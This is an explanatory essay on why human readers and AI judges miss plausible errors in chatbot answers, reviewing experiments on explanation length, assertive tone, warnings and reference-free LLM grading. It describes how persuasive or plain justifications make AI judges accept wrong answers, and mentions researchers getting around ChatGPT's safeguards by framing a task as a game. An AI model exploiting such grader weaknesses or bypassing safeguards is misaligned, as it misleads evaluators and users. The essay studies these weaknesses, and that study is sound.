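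Expertise doesn't protect against every error, however. Tversky and Kahneman asked doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In one case, a woman had a blood clot in the lung, which typically causes shortness of breath but very rarely partial paralysis. On average, 91% of the doctors' rankings in such cases put the combination of a typical symptom and an unlikely one above the unlikely one alone. That ranking can't be right, because a patient with both symptoms necessarily has the unlikely one. The doctors' knowledge of which symptoms were typical made the error attractive.

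Rejecting implausible answers also means losing surprising truths, and more of them are lost per false answer caught as models improve. With the newer model and the less informed judge, only 44 answers sound implausible, and 40 of them are true, so the judge rejects ten true answers for every false one. With the older model, the same policy catches about five false answers for every true one lost. A cautious judge might accept losing ten true answers to catch one false one if a false answer could do serious harm, but for most questions that would be too many.

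The true answers that a plausibility test rejects may also be the most useful ones, because a reader learns more from a truth that contradicts their expectations than from one that confirms them. The Linda problem is an example. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students the correct argument, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the invalid argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. 65% found the invalid argument more convincing. If they had been grading a chatbot by plausibility, most would have preferred the wrong answer.

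Experts can make this mistake too, particularly when a claim conflicts with the accepted view in their field. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists rejected the idea until evidence from the sea floor changed their minds in the 1960s.

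## Do human readers notice plausible errors?

The better a reader can tell true answers from false ones, the more belief a plausible answer deserves. Ordinary readers are not good at this. In one large experiment, they caught about half of the gross falsehoods and fewer than a third of the subtle ones. In another, they separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, review research on people who use chatbots for tasks such as getting health advice. They point out that researchers often fail to distinguish between doubting a response, checking it and relying on it in a decision. A user can doubt an answer and act on it anyway, or trust an answer and still look it up out of habit. Most of the experiments measure doubt, usually by asking people how accurate an answer seems.

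### Subtle and gross falsehoods

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small falsehoods are harder to detect than large ones. The researchers had GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free ChatGPT, write three answers to each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA: a true one, a "minor" falsehood with subtle fabrications, and a "major" one with blatant fabrications. They checked the true answers against other sources. For a question about the sun's colour as seen from space, the true answer was white, the minor falsehood was pale violet, and the major one was brilliant neon green.

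In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each read answers to 18 questions, six of each kind. They could like, dislike or share each answer before rating its accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). About half saw a warning with every answer. The table combines both groups.

| | True answer | Minor falsehood | Major falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating | 3.99 | 3.21 | 2.43 |
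| Judged correctly | 72% | 29% | 53% |
| Liked | 71% | 52% | 34% |
| Disliked | 10% | 28% | 48% |
| Shared | 15% | 12% | 11% |

On average, people rated the three kinds of answer in the right order, but they recognised only 29% of the minor falsehoods, compared with 72% of the true answers. They didn't necessarily believe the other 71%. An average rating of 3.21 is close to the middle of the scale, so many readers were probably unsure. Their likes are more worrying, because they liked about half of the minor falsehoods and did so before anyone asked about accuracy, as they would in ordinary use.

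After the session, 71% of participants said they had judged answers false because the claims were unverifiable. Smaller majorities cited logical errors and a lack of common sense. Those two are good reasons to reject an answer, but subtly false answers seldom contain logical errors or defy common sense. Many true statements are hard to verify, so that is a poor reason to reject an answer.

Nahar and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the falsehoods and had to present the task as a game to get around its safeguards. The falsehoods were therefore not a sample of the mistakes chatbots make, and some contained hints that they were false. The answer about the violet sun, for example, opened with "surprisingly". A wrong birthday or case number contains no such hint, so readers may catch even fewer of the errors that models make unprompted.

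### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used correct and incorrect answers that models had produced themselves. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each model also explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 explanations and, for each one, estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct.

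The researchers used AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and always rating right answers higher scores 1. For comparison, they also calculated AUC from the models' own probabilities, which users don't normally see.

| Model and questions | Correct answers | Readers' AUC | AUC of the model's probabilities |
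|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.592 | 0.781 |

So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, and their explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured how well calibrated people's confidence was. They grouped the estimates by level of confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right:

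**calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|**

Suppose a reader gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 18 (60%) are. The reader gives another 10 answers a 50% chance, and five are right. The error is the average gap between the reader's estimate and the share that were right, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is ¾ × 0.3 + ¼ × 0, or 0.225.

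Calibration and AUC measure different abilities. A reader who knew only that GPT-3.5 got 55% of these questions right, and gave every answer a 55% chance of being correct, would have no calibration error. Their AUC would be 0.5, because identical ratings can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

On the multiple-choice questions, people were mostly overconfident. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models made more mistakes than users would normally expect. This choice matters less for the AUC, which compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

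In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with no reasons, and more confident still when the explanations were long.

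Readers who saw a hundred words of reasoning were no better at spotting wrong answers than readers who saw none. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. The long explanations made both right and wrong answers more convincing. Both AUCs were lower than in the first experiment, presumably because the researchers assigned the sure and unsure wordings without regard to whether the answer was right.

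In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers after reading the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, the model was right only 39% of the time, compared with about half overall, so their doubts had some basis. But readers can recognise that an answer looks wrong without knowing the right one, and the participants' replacements were right only 33% of the time. They would have done slightly better to keep the model's answers.

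### Assertive answers

People also judge an answer by how sure it sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this effect in crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and whose ratings developers often use to evaluate and train models. In the study, models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, following hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Other instructions asked for complex or simple language.

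One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score. Another marked whether it contained particular kinds of error, including factual errors and "inconsistency", which meant misrepresenting information in the request. A third group rated how assertive and complex the texts were. The experiment covered 1,500 texts from five models. Because the instructions might have changed the real number of errors, the three researchers carefully annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

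The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did. The gap was larger for assertive texts than for cautious ones. Complex language didn't noticeably change how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious texts, which expressed doubt, than in those the models wrote without special instructions. The researchers, however, found fewer errors in the cautious texts, which tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

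The researchers' own annotations are an imperfect standard, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they are not strictly unbiased. The researchers knew what they were testing and could tell which texts sounded assertive. If they looked harder for errors in those texts, that could explain both the overall shortfall and its growth with assertiveness. Being stricter with every text would explain only the overall shortfall.

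In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the researchers sometimes swapped in a text that the model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression and then find errors to match it. If so, a good first impression would lead them to miss errors.

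Factual errors also had little influence on the overall scores that crowdworkers gave. The researchers estimated that, of all the error types, refusing to answer lowered a text's score the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although this can't show whether people liked texts for being assertive or thought good texts sounded more assertive. Rewarding a model for high overall scores therefore only weakly discourages factual errors.

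### A friendly manner

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which media researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar studied chatbots that sound like a person in conversation. Their 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style.

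People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational. This held even for claims that Liao calls ridiculous, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Most readers know enough to doubt that, so a conversational style may make them less likely to notice even some errors that are barely plausible. Liao and Sundar think conversation weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgment.

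As McVerry describes the experiment, however, every participant received false information. A conversational style might also make people believe true statements more readily. If so, it would raise their trust in everything the chatbot wrote without making them worse at telling true from false, much as longer explanations did.

Findings are mixed on whether politeness makes readers more likely to accept false answers. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) covers research at Purdue University on 517 programming questions. ChatGPT's answers contained errors 52% of the time, yet people tended to trust them because they were polite and well written. The 52% is the share of answers with errors, not the share of errors that readers missed, and it is a poor guide to current models, which are far better programmers. *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility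 to AI hallucinations*, by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, reports the opposite effect. In their experiment with a difficult quiz, polite chatbots left people less susceptible to false answers. Chatbots can be friendly in several ways, which needn't all affect a reader's judgment in the same direction.

### Three evaluators and four chatbots

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that people become less able to recognise errors as answers become more plausible and fluent. Their evidence comes from close observation of a few graders. Six communication researchers at the University of Aveiro in Portugal divided the work. One collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat, from the French company Mistral, and removed the chatbots' names. Three evaluated the answers, and the other two graded the answers themselves before analysing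 the evaluations.

The first round had ten questions about events such as the 2024 Olympics. The second had seven everyday problems, including how to get a refund for a delayed bus. In both rounds, the evaluators scored answers from 1 to 5 on a long list of qualities. The third round had six questions, several about things that don't exist. For each reply, the evaluators only had to say whether they had noticed any incorrect content, flaws or gaps.

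The evaluators often confused correctness with depth, so a brief answer could lose marks for accuracy. When a question asked which public health problem had stained the Olympics, one evaluator objected that there had been several and the chatbot had listed only one.

The evaluators also rewarded length and references. DeepSeek's answer about the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 lacked 48 of its references, yet it scored close to 5. One evaluator commented that the two references that appeared were credible. Gemini wrote 1,551 words about the bus refund, four times as many as LeChat, and they were generally satisfied with its answer.

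The evaluators missed some errors that they could have spotted without outside knowledge. One user wanted to see the cherry blossom in Japan but could travel only in mid-May. LeChat recommended three cherry blossom festivals and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. All three evaluators rated the answer relevant. DeepSeek told another user that people currently enter Portugal with a job contract, then that they can enter on a visa for job seekers, and nobody remarked on the contradiction. To notice it, a reader has to remember the first statement while reading a long answer.

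Evaluators also found fault with short answers that were correct. LeChat correctly replied that Portugal has no law forbidding AI in public schools and mentioned a relevant government measure. All three evaluators criticised the answer, one as out of date, another as incomplete and the third as off the subject. They were evidently willing to criticise, but their criticisms had little to do with whether the answer was true.

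Oliveira and colleagues emphasize a question about changes to a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", a document they had made up. Gemini replied that the charter didn't exist and then listed things UNESCO had done in the field. The analysts considered the list misleading speculation, because a charter that doesn't exist can't have changed, but none of the evaluators flagged it.

This is a weak example of human failure, because Gemini got the main point right and a reader could reasonably regard the rest as useful background. BullshitBench's strict scoring led to the same disagreement. All three evaluators caught the error when LeChat stated outright that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025.

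A better example is an "AI & Democracy Summit" in Brussels, also invented. Gemini described the summit and its outcomes, and cited credible sources that discussed the same topics but not the event. At least one of the three evaluators missed the error, though all three noticed a similar one by ChatGPT. Across the third round, the evaluators reported problems in more than 55% of cases. That figure includes complaints about gaps and about correct answers, so it isn't a detection rate.

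The study can't support the general claim about fluency because all four chatbots wrote fluently, and the researchers never compared their answers with clumsier versions containing the same errors. The researchers also changed the questions and the scoring form in every round, so a change in the evaluators' behaviour could come from fatigue, as the researchers suggest, or from those changes. There were only three evaluators, all members of the team who knew the purpose of the work.

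Some of the errors the evaluators supposedly missed are also debatable. When asked about the social obstacles facing a Brazilian who moves to Portugal, Gemini mentioned that some prejudice against immigrants can exist. Oliveira and colleagues treat this as bias that the evaluators should have reported, but many people would call it a fair answer. The paper is also inconsistent about which chatbots were tested, because its overview table lists Claude and Copilot where the text has DeepSeek and LeChat.

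The remaining evidence is a set of believable examples. They are consistent with the controlled experiments on length, and they also show that graders given a form with many separate criteria may still mark their overall impression.

### Warnings

Readers might do better if reminded that chatbots make mistakes. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues used a warning that read, "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The wording closely followed the notice ChatGPT displayed at the time.

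| | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating of minor falsehoods | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating of major falsehoods | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Minor falsehoods judged correctly | 25% | 32% |
| Major falsehoods judged correctly | 48% | 57% |

The warning made people slightly better at telling true answers from minor falsehoods. The gap between their ratings of the two grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points. Ratings of the true answers hardly moved, so the warning didn't make people suspicious of everything, as some research on news has found warnings can. But people still failed to recognise about two-thirds of the minor falsehoods, and they liked and shared false answers about as often as before.

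The experiment may overstate how well warnings work, because asking people to rate accuracy 18 times is itself a strong reminder to think about it. Someone using a chatbot for work sees the same small notice every day and is busy with other things.

In Liao and Sundar's 2026 experiment, some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, but the icon alone did not reduce trust. This conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to, because the warning in that study had only a small effect, accounting for about 1% of the variation in ratings of minor falsehoods and 2% for major ones. That warning was also written in words beside every answer, whereas Liao and Sundar's participants had a single exchange with the assistant.

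More basically, a general warning appears on true and false answers alike, so it can't show readers which ones need checking. Expressions of doubt can, if they appear more often on false answers than on true ones.

Steyvers and colleagues tested this with data from their second experiment. They kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's own probability, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy than with ordinary explanations, and they were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

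### Expertise, time and access to sources

Knowing the subject should help a reader notice errors more than a warning does, because the reader already knows the fact that the answer misstates. The participants in the multiple-choice experiments knew little about the subjects they were tested on. When they answered with the model's help, their accuracy was within two percentage points of the model's own, which suggests that they contributed almost nothing. Results like these apply to people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know, which is a common reason for asking.

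The study by Hosking and colleagues offers some evidence that better-prepared readers find more errors. The researchers who found errors the crowdworkers missed were experts in language models, not in the subjects of the texts. They probably did better because they worked carefully and knew exactly what to look for. This is somewhat encouraging, since an employer can train people to be careful more easily than it can make them experts in every subject.

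Experience with AI doesn't seem to be enough to notice plausible errors. Oliveira and colleagues were studying the effects of generative AI in their own fields, but they gave good marks to an answer about bus refunds that relied on the rules for flights. Nahar and colleagues suggest that warnings worked in their study partly because the participants were relatively educated and used to technology. They point out that extra motivation can't help a reader who lacks the knowledge to recognise an error. A warning might therefore do less for the people who most need one, but their experiment didn't test this.

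The experiments also left little time for thought. Half of Nahar and colleagues' participants finished the whole session in under 16 minutes, which allows less than a minute for each answer even if the other questions took no time. People reading at leisure might notice more, but extra time helps only if they can use it to check the answer. A reader who doesn't know the name of a foundation's director can study a wrong name for an hour without noticing the error. Wen and colleagues' programmers, for example, spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF but accepted more faulty ones.

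Looking things up ought to make the largest difference, but some of the studies didn't allow it. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, told participants not to look up the trivia questions, since anyone with a search engine could have settled most of them. Their results therefore show only how well people judge an answer by reading it, without checking it.

Liao and Sundar gave some participants a button to check whether evidence supported the assistant's reply. One group could choose whether to click it, and another had to click it before continuing. Nearly half of those with a choice used the button. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked the button, and those who verified the information were less likely to accept the false claims.

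Some of that difference may have existed beforehand, because people who choose to check an answer are likely to be more suspicious of it. The group that had to click is a fairer test of the button's effect. Even if checking exposed every false claim, an optional button that half of users ignore would not change what that half believes. People who check only the answers that look doubtful will also miss the plausible errors.

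## Do AI judges notice plausible errors?

Developers often have a language model grade answers because it is faster and cheaper than hiring people. The makers of the chatbot Vicuna, for instance, had GPT-4 grade its replies in 2023. In reference-free grading, the AI judge doesn't see a reference answer, so it has to rely on its own knowledge and what it is shown, like the human readers who could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

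AI judges that aren't given a reference answer also miss many plausible errors, and most of these judges miss more when the answer comes with an explanation. They do much better on questions they can answer themselves.

### The same answer with an explanation

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested whether an explanation can change a judge's verdict on an answer. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that can lead models to describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 180 questions and got 84 right. Fourteen AI judges then received each image, question and answer, and chose one of four verdicts from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". They had no reference answer but could check the answer against the image.

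The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation. The judges saw no explanation, a plain justification of 80 to 100 words by GPT-5.4 mini, the reasoning that model had produced along with its answer, or its rewrite of this reasoning to be persuasive. The rewrites used 41 techniques, including flattery, threats and appeals to experts. The table gives averages for the 14 judges.

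| | No explanation | Plain justification | Original reasoning | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

Deliberate persuasion was no better than a plain justification at getting judges to accept wrong answers. Three AI raters scored how much rhetoric each technique added, and their scores did not correlate with how many more wrong answers the judges accepted. When given an explanation, judges also accepted 36% to 39% of the answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

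The judges' overall accuracy barely changed when justifications were added, falling from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about nine more of the 84 correct ones, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. But both effects raise a model's score when a developer uses the judges to measure its accuracy. On these averages, the judges would put GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy at about 67% without justifications and 78% with plain ones, although its real accuracy on these questions was 47%.

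### Discriminability and the criterion

A judge can accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling them from correct ones or because it has become more likely to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, measures these two effects separately.

Suppose each answer gives the judge an impression of how likely it is to be right. Correct answers make a better impression on average, but some wrong answers make a better impression than some correct ones. The judge accepts every answer that makes an impression above a certain threshold. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If c is zero, the judge has no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers,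 and if it is negative, the judge is lenient.

Neither quantity is directly visible, but Cai and colleagues calculate both from the rejection rates:

**d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)**

**c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]**

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas assume that the impressions of correct and wrong answers both follow bell curves with the same spread.

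| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| z(wrong answers rejected) | z(0.424) = −0.192 | z(0.297) = −0.533 |
| z(correct answers rejected) | z(0.233) = −0.729 | z(0.126) = −1.146 |
| Discriminability, d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Criterion, c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The judges became much more lenient but hardly more discerning. Cai and colleagues calculated the criterion and discriminability for each judge before averaging, which gives a similar result. The criterion fell by 0.39, while discriminability rose by 0.04, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Long explanations had a similar effect on human readers in a study by Steyvers and colleagues.

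The judges were lenient even without explanations. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar leniency in 12 judges that rated single responses to text prompts. Their ratings clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

Leniency also changes how informative a verdict is. Without explanations, the judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. With plain justifications, the ratio fell to 1.24, so acceptance became weaker evidence that an answer was right. The judges also rejected far fewer answers overall, but rejection became stronger evidence that an answer was wrong, because they rejected wrong answers 2.4 times as often as correct ones, up from 1.8 times.

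### What changed the verdicts

The judges might have been responding to the mere presence of an explanation, so Cai and colleagues tried two controls. One was text about "key visual elements" that was vague enough to fit any image. The other was real reasoning about a different question from the same field.

Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter. They rejected 45.5% of wrong answers and 25.1% of correct ones. Mismatched explanations made them far stricter, raising the figures to 74.5% and 54.0%. Discriminability hardly changed in either case. The judges were told to assess only the final answer, so rejecting a correct answer because of a mismatched explanation was also a mistake.

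The mismatched explanations were about as fluent as the genuine ones by automatic measures, and people rated them as fairly readable. But people gave them only 1.9 out of 5 for coherence as reasoning for the answer, compared with about 4.5 for the genuine explanations they rated. This is good evidence that fluency alone did not persuade the judges, and that an explanation had to support the particular answer.

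Two of the 14 judges did not become more lenient. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without explanations and 67.7% with plain ones. Empty text made it stricter by about the same amount, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna went from rejecting 28.1% of wrong answers to 38.5%, and it also rejected fewer correct ones, so it became more discerning, with d′ rising by 0.50. Empty text raised its d′ by 0.29, so the explanations' content can't account for all of the improvement.

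Justifications sometimes misled Luna too. The researchers also tested 12 of the judges on 120 questions about everyday photographs, where a plain justification reduced the share of wrong answers that Luna rejected from 75.0% to 70.8%. The average for the 12 judges fell from 73.0% to 57.5%. It fell further, to 50.3%, when the researchers drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The box showed only where the object was, which is no evidence that the answer was right.

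The effect may be larger in ordinary use. In most of the tests, the judge received the answer and the explanation separately, but a chatbot usually combines them in one reply. When the researchers combined them in tests with six open models, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 points when the two were separate.

### Telling the judge to be careful

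Cai and colleagues tried adding a sentence of advice to the instructions for ten judges grading answers with persuasive explanations. The table shows the two most effective sentences, with d′ and c calculated from the average rejection rates.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| Explanation, no advice | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
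| Explanation, "be conservative" | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Explanation, "determine your own answer" first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |

The paper describes these as improvements of 25% and 13% in rejecting wrong answers, but those are relative increases. Neither instruction brought the judges near the 40.2% of wrong answers they rejected without explanations. The instructions mainly made the judges somewhat less lenient, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed about the same. Three other instructions made almost no difference on average: warning the judges that the explanation might bias them, warning them that it might be persuasive, and asking them to summarise it first.

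The results also varied between judges. When asked to be cautious, Gemma 3-12B rejected nearly twice as many wrong answers (48.5%, up from 25.8%), but its rejections of correct answers more than doubled, from 9.8% to 24.8%. InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer wrong answers when asked to be cautious.

This was not a fair test of working out the answer first, because the judges had little opportunity to do so. The instructions also required them to output only their final verdict, and the researchers had set the commercial models' reasoning to its lowest level.

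### Reasoning as evidence

An explanation can also help a judge, because it may contain a mistake the judge can see. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this using only text in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Judges graded answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without its reasoning. The model answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. When asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was, for example, it named Amanda Kessel and reasoned that she was a fan with a connection to the band, but the reference answer is Lisa Stelly.

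The published figures are shares of all answers. The table converts them into shares of the wrong and the correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50%, 81% | 16%, 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 11%, 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45%, 23% | 9%, 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 9%, 44% |

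Qwen3-14B, one of the weaker judges, became far more lenient, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter, and their overall accuracy rose by 13 and 8 percentage points, respectively. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning to find errors.

The accuracy figures support this less than they seem to. More than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy by rejecting more of them. Discriminability, the signal detection measure of how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6 for Claude and from about 1.5 to 1.4 for DeepSeek. Only 116 of the answers were correct, so these drops could be due to chance, but they give no sign that either judge improved. On a second set of questions, which required combining several facts, DeepSeek again became stricter, and its accuracy fell slightly. Every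 judge accepted more answers with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3.1 than with no reasoning.

Tu and colleagues also tried to separate style from substance. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days, and left the answers unchanged. When the statements came at the beginning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 87% to 58%. They had much less effect at the end. Making all four statements false lowered Qwen3-14B's rate a little further, to 53%, but raised GPT-4o's to 23%.

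Interrupting the argument therefore affected these two judges' verdicts more than adding falsehoods to it. The researchers call the interruption a loss of fluency, but each inserted sentence was fluent. A judge might also reasonably trust an answer less if it starts discussing astronomy in the middle of a question about music. But DeepSeek-V3.1 was too cautious. It accepted only 1% of the answers with true statements added at the beginning, although 45% of the answers in this experiment were correct.

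### When the judge knows the answer

A judge that can answer a question can more easily reject a plausible error. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *No Free Labels*, using 160 questions and reference answers written by finance professionals. One question asks for the 2023 expense on a two-year telephone lease that began in April, with $3,000 paid at the start and two later payments of $9,000 each. The lease costs $21,000 in total, or $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. A reply of $3,000, the amount paid that year, would look reasonable to many people.

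Six models answered these questions and 40 others on mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked the responses and failed any that contained an error. Five of the six models then served as judges. The table shows how well GPT-4o's verdicts on single responses agreed with the experts'. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| Questions that GPT-4o had itself answered | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
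|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

When GPT-4o judged answers to questions it had got wrong itself, it agreed with the experts only slightly more often than chance would predict. Giving it a correct reference answer solved most of the problem. The judges in this study, unlike those in the other two, could reason in writing before each verdict, and the researchers took the majority verdict from five attempts. So letting a judge reason first isn't enough if it still can't work out the answer.

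A bad reference answer can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the experts' answers to reach a wrong conclusion while keeping the same style. With these edited references, agreement across the five judges was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the original answers. An unrelated reference did not cause such a drop. Bad references also occur in practice. The researchers checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used test, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

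Persuasive explanations can mislead judges even on questions they can answer themselves. JUPE includes 70 easy questions paired with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation, but only about 77% when there was a persuasive one.

Sometimes the information a judge needs is in a document it hasn't seen. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an assistant that was asked the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in three attempts, but it found the error when it also saw the passages, one of which gave a price range. The researchers, who work for an AI company, also compared three judges on another set of texts. The best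 judge without the source did worse than the weakest judge with it, although the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

### Newer judges

Some of these results probably overstate the weakness of the best current models. On the photographs, plain justifications reduced the rate at which the three strongest commercial judges in JUPE (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna) rejected wrong answers by at most 4.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 20.3 points for the open models. The average for all 14 judges on the main questions is therefore a poor guide to how any particular strong model performs. Strong models can still be affected, however, as GPT-5.4's rate fell by 8.3 points on the main questions.

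Giving the judge time to reason could matter even more. Cai and colleagues dropped any question that GPT-5.4 got wrong with extended thinking. With its reasoning turned off for judging, the same model answered only 59% of the main questions correctly. A judge with time to think might recognise many of the wrong answers that GPT-5.4 accepted. The researchers asked six open models to reason before giving a verdict, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points out of 100. But those models were fairly small, and nobody repeated the main experiment with a strong judge reasoning at length.

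The figures from Krumdick and colleagues are older still, because their judges date from 2024. GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, and newer models should answer more of them. That would leave the judge guessing on fewer questions, but it wouldn't improve its guesses.

This limitation is most serious when developers need to grade a new model that is better than any available judge. They can have people check some of the answers and use the results to correct for the judge's leniency. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, this method still requires at least half as many human-checked answers as grading without an AI judge.

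## Which evaluations measured plausibility and reported it as quality?

Human and AI judges both miss many plausible errors, so a model can earn high ratings with false answers. This does no harm if researchers report the ratings as a measure of how convincing the answers are, but it is misleading to call the result "quality", because readers will assume that quality includes being right. OpenAI mostly avoided this mistake with GPT-2. Google made it with one chatbot and corrected it with the next. Vicuna's developers made it in a headline and partly retracted the claim in a footnote.

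### GPT-2 and believable fake news

In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news. To judge how convincing the text was, it gave access to two researchers, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would.

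Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe a second study without this human selection. It tested three versions of GPT-2, with 200 readers for each. Every reader saw one story, which the model had generated from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Readers gave the story separate ratings from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10.

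The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, 6.91. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. OpenAI cited the small size of this increase as a reason to release the largest version.

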